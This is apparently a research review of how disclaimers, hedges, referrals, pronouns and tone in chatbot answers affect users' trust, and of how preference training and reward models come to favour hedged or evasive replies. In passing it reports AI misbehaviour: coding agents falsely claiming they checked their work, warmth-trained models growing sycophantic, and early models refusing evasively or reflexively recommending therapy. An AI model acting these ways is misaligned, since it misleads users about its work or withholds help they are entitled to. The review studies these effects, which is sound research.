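*Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) reports the clearest effect on behaviour, from a small experiment on voice assistants run before ChatGPT existed. Each of 32 people read four medication questions aloud to four simulated assistants. All the replies contained advice that clinicians had judged harmful in context. In one case, a user with asthma who took a blood thinner wanted something for a headache, and the assistant listed painkillers including Advil, a brand of ibuprofen. Half of the replies ended with a disclaimer that the information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor".

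Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 trials with the disclaimer and in 4 of the 64 without it. That is a large difference, but in 70% of the trials with the disclaimer, participants still did not plan to contact one. Participants chose to follow the harmful advice in 54 of all 128 trials. The researchers link that choice to a different part of the reply, where the assistant first repeated the participant's question. Participants followed the advice 33 times when the assistant had repeated the question correctly and 21 times when it had garbled it, a difference that was only just significant.

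In the interviews afterwards, participants understood the same one-sentence disclaimer differently. One liked it because "real companies always have a disclaimer", and another dismissed it as "Cover Yourself". A third took the statement about responsibility as a recommendation, and remembered the assistant saying "consult your doctor", which it hadn't.

Participants only reported what they intended to do in imagined situations. Each participant also heard assistants with and without the disclaimer within an hour, so the disclaimer probably stood out more than it would in daily use.

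*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, tested reliability disclaimers in a real course. In spring 2024, 199 computer science students answered a hard database question on their own and could then revise their answers with help from a GPT-4 tutor. For about half of them, the researchers instructed the tutor to end every reply with a reminder of its limitations, such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy".

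The tutor was bad at this question. Students' scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1 after they used it, but their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a 7-point scale.

| | Disclaimer | No disclaimer | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score (out of 1) | −0.05 | −0.14 | .06 |
| Changes made to the answer | 1.04 | 1.26 | .19 |
| Words per message to the tutor | 26.0 | 22.0 | .03 |

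Bo and colleagues conclude that disclaimers made students less susceptible to wrong advice. Both results were in that direction, but the difference in scores narrowly missed significance and the difference in the number of changes was far from significant. Ratings of trust didn't differ significantly either. The model wrote the disclaimer and the advice together, so the instruction could also have changed the rest of the tutor's replies. If students did rely on the tutor less, that helped only because the tutor was so often wrong, as was the AI in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

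Metzger and colleagues (2024) compared a disclaimer with a chatbot's style in *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, an online study with 594 participants and a mock-up chatbot. Telling participants in advance about possible errors did not affect their trust. An authoritative style increased it, and participants who trusted the chatbot more also had more favourable attitudes to the subject of the conversation afterwards. Villavicencio and colleagues wrongly cite this study as evidence that disclaimers reduce over-trust.

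A null result from one mock-up doesn't prove that disclaimers can't affect trust. But the comparison reflects ordinary use reasonably well, since users typically read one line about possible errors and then several confidently worded paragraphs.

### What users write next

Records of real conversations show what people do when nobody has set them a task. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) collected 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message. In about three quarters of these pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model sorted those replies into checking ("What is your source?"), challenging ("The notice says Monday") and accepting, which meant carrying on without doing either. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the time.

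When an answer included a suggestion to verify it, the ratio of checking to accepting was 23% higher and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 24% higher. Disclaimers were also associated with more checking and challenging. So these phrases accompany a general increase in pushback and don't seem to encourage checking in particular.

The wording may not be the cause. Biswas and Lin controlled for topic, model and answer length, but not for whether the answer was right, and chatbots may add warnings to weaker answers that users would have questioned anyway. The data also don't include checks made outside the chat, which are the most useful kind. A user who looks something up on another website and then carries on chatting counts as accepting the answer, while one who asks the chatbot "Are you sure?" counts as checking it, even though this only asks the system that may have made the mistake.

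### Where the medical disclaimers went

Disclaimers about the speaker, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", have become rare in models' answers to medical questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted these disclaimers in answers from models released over four years. The models answered 500 questions that patients commonly search for, each asked three times.

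| Models released in | Number of models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The yearly averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The averages weight each model equally, and in 2024 one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had a disclaimer rate of 57.2%. The other eight averaged about 1.3%, so most new models had already dropped the disclaimer by then.

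Disclaimers were never common in answers to questions like the one about ibuprofen. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions.

Sharma and colleagues treat the decline as a safety problem, because users may mistake a fluent answer for one a clinician has approved. But they deliberately excluded advice to see a doctor from their count, so their figures don't show that models stopped giving it. They also queried the models through developer interfaces, which would miss any fixed warning on a chatbot's web page. Villavicencio and colleagues describe such warnings as ubiquitous on the major platforms.

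*Curbside Chatbots* (2026), the newest count, measured referrals and disclaimers separately in 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health. Of these answers, 85% recommended consulting a professional and 11% included a disclaimer that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified. The figures were 95% and 14% when the question came from a patient or caregiver, and 66% and 6% when it came from a clinician.

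Mental health was always one of the subjects where disclaimers were most frequent, so the 11% doesn't mean that they have come back since 2025. Models also differ widely. Twenty-one of the 41 used the disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers. If every model gave the same number of answers, the other 20 must have used it in about a fifth of theirs on average.

Models now seem to refer people to a professional far more often than they describe their own limits. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), which reviews such audits, reports that disclaimers and referrals change form over time and become more common as the medical problem becomes more urgent. A referral is probably better for the user than a description of the model's limits, since it at least recommends something to do. Sharma and colleagues' data on medical images are also somewhat reassuring. Models that read the images more accurately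 used fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), though newer models could be more accurate and add fewer disclaimers for unrelated reasons.

### When every answer has one

Like a hedge on every answer, a disclaimer on every answer can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. At most, users may trust the whole system less the first time they read "AI can make mistakes".

Readers also stop paying attention to things that never change, which psychologists call *habituation*. Several participants in Bickmore and colleagues' study said they would stop taking the warning seriously if they heard it every time. Bo and colleagues caution that the effect of their disclaimer could wear off. Neither study followed people long enough to find out, so habituation to chatbot disclaimers is reasonable to expect, but there is little direct evidence for it.

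Asking people whether a disclaimer influenced them won't settle whether it did. Todkar (2026) surveyed 52 people for *The Transparency Trap*, asking them to rate from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion of a short text. The average was between 3.2 and 3.4 for texts with a disclaimer, depending on where it appeared, and 3.1 for texts without one. Because people reported almost as much influence when there was no disclaimer, their ratings are not a good guide to the effect of a real one. A better test would give people a chatbot for several weeks and record how often they follow up its warnings in the first week and the last.

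Referrals could lose their effect in the same way. A user who reads "talk to a professional" in 95% of answers about mental health has little reason to notice it when waiting to get help would be dangerous.

### When only some answers have one

The obvious remedy, putting warnings only where they matter, can make answers without a warning look safe. Pennycook and colleagues found this problem with false news stories and named it the *implied truth effect*. Fact-checkers can label only some false stories, and readers may assume that a story without a label has been checked and found true.

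The reasoning behind this can be perfectly sound. Suppose a chatbot gives right answers with probability *r*, and puts a warning on a fraction *f* of its wrong answers and on none of its right ones. Then

P(right | no warning) = *r* ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*))

If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and puts warnings on half of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, an answer without a warning has an 89% chance of being right, so readers have good reason to trust it more. They will trust it too much if they think the warnings are more selective than they are. If the chatbot adds warnings to right and wrong answers equally often, an answer has an 80% chance of being right with or without one, and readers have no reason to trust answers without warnings more.

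Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested the idea in two experiments in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In the first, 5,271 Americans judged the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The tag lowered the average accuracy rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average rating of untagged false headlines rose to 0.229. Both effects are small. Of the participants who were asked about the untagged headlines, 21.5% thought that somebody had checked and verified them.

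The second experiment used a more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red on three quarters of the false headlines. Its 1,568 participants said whether they would consider sharing each story.

| False headlines | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| No stamps on any headline | 29.8% |
| Stamped "FALSE" | 16.1% |
| Unstamped, while others carried "FALSE" | 36.2% |

Another group also saw "TRUE" stamped on most of the true headlines. In this group, the implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, because a headline without a stamp was now clearly unchecked.

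Pennycook and colleagues studied news headlines, so their result applies to chatbots only by analogy. People see tagged and untagged headlines side by side, whereas a chatbot's answers may arrive days apart. Headline tags also come from an outside fact-checker, while a chatbot has to catch its own mistakes. When it misses one, it will usually give no warning, so a missing warning is weaker evidence of accuracy than a missing tag. Still, people in Zhou and colleagues' experiments relied on answers with plain openings as readily as on those with confident ones, so they may well take a missing warning as assurance.

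Habituation and implied truth also limit each other to some extent, because people who no longer notice warnings won't notice when one is missing. Implied truth should therefore be strongest when warnings are rare enough to stand out but common enough for people to expect them.

A chatbot could copy the "TRUE" stamp by marking the answers it has checked, for example with "I compared this with the leaflet for your medicine". This would help only if the chatbot had done the check. Yang and colleagues found that false claims of this kind are common in coding agents' reports.

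### "Not medical advice" or "which pill do you take?"

The user with a headache at eleven at night could read either of these after an answer about ibuprofen:

- "I am an AI, not a doctor, and this is not medical advice."
- "I don't know which blood pressure pill you take. If it's ramipril, don't take ibuprofen, because together they can damage your kidneys. Check the packet, and ask a pharmacist if you aren't sure."

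The fixed disclaimer would fit any medical answer, so it doesn't help the user decide whether to take this tablet. With the specific one, the user knows what the danger is, why the chatbot is unsure and what to check before morning. People should also be less likely to stop noticing it, because its wording depends on the question.

None of the experiments above compared a fixed disclaimer with a specific one, but two results suggest that a specific one has its own risks. Bickmore and colleagues' participants described the fixed disclaimer as canned, but trusted assistants that showed they understood the question. They also followed harmful advice more often after the assistant correctly paraphrased their question. A warning that mentions the user's pill shows the same understanding, so it could make a wrong answer more persuasive. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, people who saw individual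 doubtful words shaded agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no shading.

The implied truth effect could occur within a single answer. A user with a stomach ulcer, which ibuprofen can make worse, might read the warning about kidneys and assume that the chatbot would have mentioned ulcers if they mattered.

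## Does impersonal wording make a model seem colder?

Impersonal wording may also affect how users think a chatbot regards them. Someone who reads "a healthcare professional should be consulted" can understand the advice and still find it cold. Without an "I" or a "you" in the answer, they may no longer feel that somebody is dealing with their problem.

In experiments on customer service, employees who write "I" seem more caring. But in experiments on AI, replacing "I" with "the system" has changed little overall, while a friendly greeting has made an AI seem much warmer.

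### Warmth and competence

Psychologists have found that people judge one another largely on two dimensions. *Warmth* is how well-meaning someone seems, including how friendly, kind and sincere. *Competence* is how capable they seem of achieving their aims. A brilliant but brusque doctor, for example, seems competent but not very warm.

The simplest way to measure these impressions is to ask people about them. In *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked "How warm was the agent?" and "How competent was the agent?", each on a 5-point scale. Other researchers average the answers to several questions. In *(I'm) Happy to Help (You)*, a study of customer service, Packard, Moore and McFerran (2018) measured empathy by asking how understanding, empathetic and concerned an employee seemed. They also asked whether the employee tried hard, took the initiative and acted on the customer's behalf.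 Empathy is close to warmth, but trying hard is not the same as competence, since people can try hard and fail.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,000 interactions between people and language models. Warmth and competence both predicted how much people trusted a model and how useful they found it, but only warmth predicted how humanlike it seemed. So people may see a competent model as a good tool and a warm one as more like a person.

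### Employees who say "I"

Companies tend to avoid "I" when they write to customers. When Packard and colleagues emailed 40 large online retailers, every reply contained "we" and only 45% contained "I". The researchers also showed customer service managers two versions of a reply, and 92% preferred the one with "we".

Customers preferred company replies that used "I" rather than "we". Researchers took real replies from six companies and changed "we" to "I" wherever the meaning stayed the same. Among 211 Canadian students, average satisfaction rose from 4.48 to 5.32 on a 7-point scale.

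That experiment couldn't show whether "I" helped or "we" hurt, so the next one added a version with no pronoun. In it, 159 Americans imagined asking a retailer about an order that hadn't arrived. The reply said "I found that the order is leaving the warehouse", the same sentence with "we", or "The order is leaving the warehouse". A combined score for satisfaction and willingness to buy averaged 5.19 with "I", 4.01 with "we" and 4.38 with no pronoun. The scores for "we" and no pronoun did not differ significantly, which suggests that "I" helped.

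The version with no pronoun is the closest to an impersonal chatbot. Compared with that version, using "I" raised ratings of empathy by about 0.6 points and ratings of acting on the customer's behalf by about 0.95. Some of the increase may come from information more than tone, because a customer who reads "I found" learns that somebody looked up the order.

The advantage of "I" over "we" also disappeared when customers had another reason to think the employee cared. In another experiment, 159 students imagined buying jeans, and a salesperson who said "I" scored 6.04, compared with 5.57 for one who said "we". When the story had already described her as understanding the customer's tastes and going out of her way to help, the scores were 5.96 for "I" and 6.09 for "we". A question about which blood pressure pill the user takes already shows some interest in their case, so leaving out "I" may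 not make a chatbot that asks it seem much colder.

Adding "you" is no sure way to sound warmer. Packard and colleagues asked 451 Americans to imagine emailing a company about a return, and compared three replies:

| Reply | Empathy (1–7) |
|---|---|
| "If the username is available, the account can be looked into" | 4.30 |
| "If your username is available, your account can be looked into" | 4.31 |
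| "If you have your username, you can look into the account" | 3.77 |

Adding "your" to the passive sentence made no difference. The active sentence seemed colder than either passive, probably because it leaves the customer to do the work. If so, changing "a healthcare professional should be consulted" to "you should consult a healthcare professional" would make the advice clearer, but the user could still feel sent away.

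All these employees were human, and when an employee says "I", it suggests that a particular person has taken on the problem. Users may not assume the same when a chatbot says "I".

### Does the passive voice create distance?

In five studies with American, Australian, British and Canadian participants, Chan and Maglio (2020) found in *The Voice of Cognition* that activities felt more hypothetical and further away in time and space when described in the passive voice than in the active. *Using active voice conveys a sense of immediacy*, the University of Toronto's summary of the research, gives the example "a trip was taken by me". Listeners may assume that this trip happened longer ago and further away than if the speaker had said "I took a trip", and may be less sure that it happened at all.

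If the passive warning "the kidneys can be damaged by this combination" makes the danger feel more hypothetical than "this combination can damage the kidneys", some readers will take it less seriously. The university's summary includes a similar concern about health messages on sunscreen.

But a reader can feel far from an event without finding the writer cold. Chan and Maglio report distance in time, space and likelihood, and a reader can think a trip happened long ago without liking the traveller any less. "A trip was taken by me" is also odd English, so people could be reacting to the awkwardness.

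Chan and Maglio also concluded that the passive makes people think more abstractly. They relied on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant things more abstractly. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) tested this claim with 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*. The effect of distance in time was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study, and the effect of distance in space was 0.04, compared with 0.55. These results cast doubt on the link between distance and abstract thinking, but the study did not test whether the passive makes events feel distant.

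### "Here's what the system found"

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults each ask a simulated AI system 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. To test the effect of self-reference, they began every answer with "Here's what I found" for some participants and "Here's what the system found" for others, and kept the rest of the answer the same. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard them in a synthetic voice.

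Using "I" had no overall effect on how humanlike or trustworthy people found the system, but it led them to rate the medication answers as more accurate and the career answers as less accurate. Cohn and colleagues suggest that "I" may make a system sound like an expert on medication but subjective about careers. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why "I" had no such effect on answers about health.

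People also rated the medication answers as less risky when the system used "I". But they were rating how risky it would be if the system got the information wrong, so the ratings concern how much an error would matter and don't show that people thought one was less likely.

The experiment is large, but it tests a small change. Both versions had the same fairly impersonal text after the opening. Participants also saw that opening 20 times, so they may have stopped reading it. Cohn and colleagues didn't ask about warmth. They measured how humanlike the system seemed by adding up ratings for authenticity, humanness, awareness, realism and competence, and a system could score well on all five and still seem cold.

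*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment, with 1,530 Americans, which again found no overall effect of "I". Participants aged 18 to 26 found the system less humanlike and trusted it less than older participants did, but the effect of the pronoun did not vary by generation.

A small student experiment came closer to measuring warmth by asking participants to rate a chatbot's benevolence. The 24 participants answered trivia questions with a chatbot that called itself "I" or "the system" and sounded either certain or uncertain. Benevolence ratings did not differ significantly between the four versions, but with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect. When the chatbot was uncertain, people rated its integrity higher if it said "I" (3.52 out of 5)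 than if it said "the system" (3.03). This would fit the idea that admitting a weakness makes a speaker seem honest, but the result needs to be replicated. In interviews, many participants said they hadn't noticed what the chatbot called itself, and those who did notice disagreed about which they preferred.

### What a friendly greeting does

Greetings have a much clearer effect on warmth. In *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou and colleagues reused the game from *Relying on the Unreliable*, in which players decide whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up. Fifty people played with two agents that expressed the same levels of confidence, but one began half of its answers with a greeting. The table shows how each greeting changed players' ratings and how often they relied on the agent, in per cent.

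| Greeting | Warmth | Competence | Human-likeness | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm happy to help!" | +49.2 | +7.3 | +15.3 | +2.9 |
| "I'm glad you're interested in geography!" | +44.8 | +15.3 | +4.4 | +2.5 |
| "Thank you for the question!" | +33.8 | +10.4 | +6.0 | +1.1 |
| "I'm here to help." | +25.5 | +2.8 | +5.3 | +0.1 |
| "I can assist you with that." | +12.7 | +4.8 | −8.0 | +1.7 |
| Average | +33.2 | +8.1 | +4.6 | +1.7 |

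The greeting "Thank you for the question!" has no "I", but it made the agent seem warmer than two greetings with "I" did. "I can assist you with that" added the least warmth and made the agent seem less humanlike. Friendliness therefore seems to matter more than the pronoun, which may be why the experiments with "the system" found so little effect.

Zhou and colleagues found that the greetings raised users' ratings of both the AI's warmth and its competence, even though people often assume that a very warm person is less competent and a very competent person is less warm. A developer probably doesn't have to make a chatbot sound cold for users to think it competent.

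The greetings raised reliance only slightly. Zhou and colleagues also report that players who saw the greeting agent as more competent relied on it 30% more, but this compares different groups of players and isn't an effect of the greetings. Warmth and human-likeness were also strongly correlated with reliance, but competence mattered most when the researchers analysed all three together.

As in the earlier game, players saw only the opening words, so a greeting would probably count for less in a full answer.

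### Refusals that sound personal and cold

First-person wording can be cold too. Few people would call the refusal "I can't help with that" warm, even though it is active and has "I" as its subject.

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. Most of the models usually justified a refusal by saying that the request was harmful, illegal or wrong, rather than by citing their own rules, as in "my guidelines don't allow this". Citing rules puts the responsibility on the company. A moral reason judges the request, and so to some extent the person who made it, which is harsh on a user who had an innocent purpose.

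People usually soften a refusal to help the other person save face. The models mostly compensated for a refusal by offering a safer alternative, and did little to address the user's feelings. None of the 77 refusals that the researchers labelled by hand contained a softening hedge. This suggests that models refuse quite plainly, whether or not they hedge when giving advice.

An apology doesn't necessarily make a refusal seem less cold. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, found that chatbot refusals tend to open with an apology and then move to moral evaluation. A user who reads "I'm sorry" and is then told that the request was unethical may well remember the judgment.

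According to Li and colleagues' summary, Wester, Schrills and colleagues found in *As an AI language model, I cannot* (2024) that people considered brief denials more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than replies that gave some information or pointed them elsewhere. But the longer replies also offered more help, so people may have been reacting to that as well as to the tone.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment with 480 participants, has the same problem. Each person read eight replies to requests that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose, such as asking for classic jokes for a book or to offend people. Each reply was a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that offered related information, a *partial answer* (general information without details that anyone could act on), or a full answer.

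Partial answers cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Participants reacted best to full answers, even when their assigned purpose was harmful. The purpose had almost no effect on their reactions, which depended mainly on whether the reply matched what they expected.

These results suggest that users care a lot about getting help, but they don't isolate the effect of tone. A partial answer gives the user some information and avoids saying no, and either could explain why people preferred it. The researchers also made the partial answers deliberately vague so that they would look cooperative. A user could like such an answer because they hadn't noticed what was missing. Someone asking about a drug interaction, for example, might wrongly believe they had been told everything that mattered.

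A reply's warmth and helpfulness can vary independently. Suppose someone who missed yesterday's blood pressure pill asks whether to take two today. "I'm so sorry, I know a missed pill is worrying, but I can't advise on doses" is warm but doesn't answer the question. "A double dose should not be taken. The next dose should be taken at the usual time" is impersonal but tells the user what to do. An experiment could measure the effects of warmth and helpfulness separately by also testing a warm, helpful reply and a cold, unhelpful one.

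### The case for impersonal wording

Some people think chatbots should sound less human. Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, objects to models that write in an informal first person designed to seem natural. The worry is that users who treat a model as a person will trust it like a friend, even though it can be wrong in ways a friend would not be. In Cohn and colleagues' first experiment, people who found the system more humanlike also found it more trustworthy. The researchers advise designers to consider alternatives to "I", partly because "I" made medication answers seem more accurate when the information was identical.

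There is little evidence that removing "I" would do much. Removing it had no overall effect on trust in either of Cohn's experiments. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, 2024) examined how companies describe their products. Its 954 participants were no more likely to trust a system with a humanlike description than one without. The study tested descriptions of systems, not a chatbot's own words, but the result is another reason to doubt that a few humanlike phrases make people trust AI too much.

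There is more reason to worry about training a model to be warm. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained models on existing answers rewritten in a warmer style. The rewriting instructions asked for empathy, reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and an informal tone, as if speaking to a trusted friend, but required every factual detail to stay the same. The training still made models less accurate and more *sycophantic*, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

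So even when the training examples change only the style, a developer can't assume that the model will change only in style. One possible explanation is that people who comfort others often avoid contradicting them, and a model that learns to comfort may learn to do the same. If a worried user writes "I've already taken the ibuprofen, I'm sure it's fine", a reassuring reply could easily agree when it should ask about the blood pressure pill.

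This result is a stronger argument against training for a warm personality than against using the word "I". The rewritten answers combined many features, including reassurance, contractions and a friendly "we", so the result doesn't show which one caused the errors. A chatbot can also use "I" without sounding warm, as in "I don't know which pill you take".

Impersonal wording can encourage too much trust, much as a friendly tone can. Chan and Maglio note that the passive makes a description seem more objective. "It is recommended that ibuprofen be avoided" could sound like an official guideline even when the model is the only source of the recommendation. Some users would then trust the answer because they think it comes from an authority.

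### Why warmth and informativeness need separate measures

Suppose a developer compares a chatbot before and after safety training by asking users to rate each answer from 1 to 7. After training, the answers contain more sympathy and less advice. If users like the sympathy as much as they miss the advice, the average rating stays the same. The developer might conclude that nothing important has changed, even though users know less about what to do.

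A developer can also make the opposite mistake. If training makes answers colder without removing information, ratings may fall, and the developer may add facts when users wanted a friendlier tone. Packard and colleagues found that satisfaction scores went up when replies used "I", so a developer can't tell from satisfaction scores alone what users learned.

A single trust score has a similar weakness. In the student experiment, the uncertain chatbot that said "I" got the lowest average rating for competence and the highest for integrity. Combining the two ratings would hide both results. In *Rel-A.I.*, greetings had a large effect on warmth and hardly any on reliance, so warmth ratings aren't a good substitute for observing what people do.

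An answer's informativeness is best measured by what readers can do with it. In an experiment with the two ibuprofen answers, researchers should ask about the tablet before asking about the chatbot's warmth and competence, because people who have just called a chatbot caring may feel they ought to follow its advice.

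## What in safety training rewards hedged, impersonal answers?

A chatbot can end up writing "a healthcare professional should be consulted" even if its developer never asked for that style. Training rewards whole answers, so a phrase can spread because raters like it or because it often appears in answers they like for other reasons. Some safety scores also count cautious phrases directly. But raters and reward models give lower scores to other hedges, especially "I'm not sure", so training doesn't simply make models more cautious.

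### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published an early and unusually detailed account of the process. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, went through four steps:

1. They gave paid crowdworkers loose instructions. Workers chatted with a model and saw two replies at each turn. When they wanted help, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. When they were *red-teaming*, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful one. The researchers mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.
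2. They collected the choices. The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.
3. They trained a reward model to give the better reply in each pair a higher score.
4. They trained the chatbot against the reward model's scores, with a small penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

The result depends a good deal on the raters' tastes. At one stage, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data, and workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

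### What a 70% preference is worth

Reward models usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Turning this around gives the gap in score that a given preference implies:

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

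Suppose raters compare the two ibuprofen answers and prefer the hedged one 70% of the time. The implied gap between their reward scores is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85 points. A 50% preference would imply no gap, and a 90% preference would imply a gap of about 2.2 points.

Training on these scores can lead a chatbot to hedge nearly always, rather than 70% of the time. Its total reward is the score minus a penalty, which is λ times its drift from the starting model. This total is highest when the odds of a hedge are e^(0.85 ÷ λ) times what they were before training. If the chatbot originally hedged 20% of such answers, the best share is 37% when λ is 1 and 99.9% when λ is 0.1. Bai and colleagues used a λ of 0.001 and thought the penalty probably had little effect.

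Real training stops well short of this optimum, and a hedge that raises the score on one question may lower it on another. Still, the calculation shows how training on a moderate preference for hedged answers can produce a chatbot that hardly ever writes a plain answer, even though three in ten raters preferred the plain one.

### Rewarded for the company it keeps

Raters may favor hedged answers without caring about the hedge. In another invented example, raters compare 100 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair includes "consult a professional." That answer is the safer one in 75 pairs. Raters ignore the phrase and pick the safer answer 90% of the time, so the answer with the phrase wins 75 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.1 = 70 comparisons.

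A reward model that detected only the phrase would still give it 0.85 points, while one that detected safety perfectly would give 2.2 points for safety and nothing for the phrase. Real reward models probably fall in between, because the word "consult" is much easier to detect than a dangerous drug combination.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) examines how reward models learn to favour harmful advice. As a harmless comparison, Puri and Prakash trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers to score the politer answer in each pair higher. The politer answers were also 29% longer and contained 37% more hedge words.

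The researchers then tested the reward model on 799 new pairs, each with one sound and one harmful answer. The correlation between the difference in score within a pair and the difference in hedges rose from 0.07 before the politeness training to 0.26 afterwards, although nobody had labelled hedges as good. Before the training, the reward model never scored the harmful answer above the sound one. Afterwards, it did so in 9.5% of pairs. Puri and Prakash suggest that hedges may be part of the reason, because the harmful answers in the test contained more of them on average.

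The politer answers also had more exclamation marks and left out useful details, so hedges may not be the only cause. The training reduced the average score gap between sound and harmful answers from 37 points to 3. Hedges could therefore have correlated more strongly with the score just because content affected it less.

For their harmful-advice data, Puri and Prakash told the model that wrote the sound answers not to default to "see a doctor" where a direct answer was safe, so that a referral wouldn't give away which answer was which. Ordinary preference data has no such protection. Reward models also often give long answers high scores whether or not they help, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), so a disclaimer may gain a little reward by making an answer longer.

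### Therapy for any complaint

Bai and colleagues found that many of their early models gave the same exaggerated replies to every remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model could probably score very well on a red-teaming prompt by replying "I can't answer that", which takes much less skill than writing a useful answer. The raters' task made this worse because red-teamers always picked the more harmful reply, so the data showed the model what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a delicate question. The researchers had wanted the model to act more like a hostage negotiator, explaining what was wrong with a request and trying to talk the person out of it. They partly solved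 the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

This is the most direct published evidence that harmlessness training can produce routine referrals, but it describes models under development and gives no counts. It also concerns evasion, which withholds the answer ("I can't answer that"), more than hedging, which gives a weak one ("caution may be advisable"). The two could have the same cause, since both make a rater less likely to find something to object to, but Bai and colleagues didn't measure hedges.

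### Harmless but not evasive

Later that year, many of the same researchers tried to train a model not to be evasive. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) say their crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. They wanted a model that would still refuse such requests but always engage with the user and explain its objections.

Their method replaces human judgments of harm with written principles. A model answers a harmful prompt, criticizes its answer against a principle and rewrites it. The researchers then train a new model on the rewritten answers. Another AI model compares pairs of answers using one of 16 principles, for example by choosing the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers trained the reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness,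 then used its scores to train the chatbot as before.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" reports that its model was "virtually never evasive" and that crowdworkers rated it less harmful than models trained on human judgments of harm. But the researchers had also started telling crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which probably lowered the scores of the older, more evasive models. An instruction to pick the less harmful reply favours "I can't answer that", and adding one sentence to the instruction can reverse this.

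Too much training led some models to use a different stock phrase, "you are valid, valued, and cared for," in reply to most red-teaming prompts. The phrase is warm but impersonal, since it doesn't say who cares for the user. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did limiting the AI judge's confidence to between 40% and 60% when it reasoned step by step before choosing. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference implies a gap of 0.41 points between the two answers' scores, compared with 4.6 points for a 99% preference, so the limit kept any single judgment from changing the chatbot much.

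### Raters mark down "I'm not sure"

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues found that raters penalized expressions of doubt, the opposite of what one would expect if raters reward caution. To find the source of models' overconfidence, the researchers searched four sets of preference data for expressions of certainty and uncertainty, and compared the answers raters chose with those they rejected.

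| | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an expression of uncertainty | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Contains an expression of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Raters were slightly biased against answers that expressed uncertainty, but they didn't favour answers that expressed certainty. Assuming the data contained equal numbers of chosen and rejected answers, raters chose about 47% of the answers that expressed uncertainty.

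A reward model trained on these data showed a far stronger bias. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and uncertain openings would mean that raters prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time, compared with 47% in the data. This mismatch may be partly because the openings had no answer after them, so the reward model was scoring text unlike anything in its training. But the comparison suggests that a reward model can greatly exaggerate a mild human preference.

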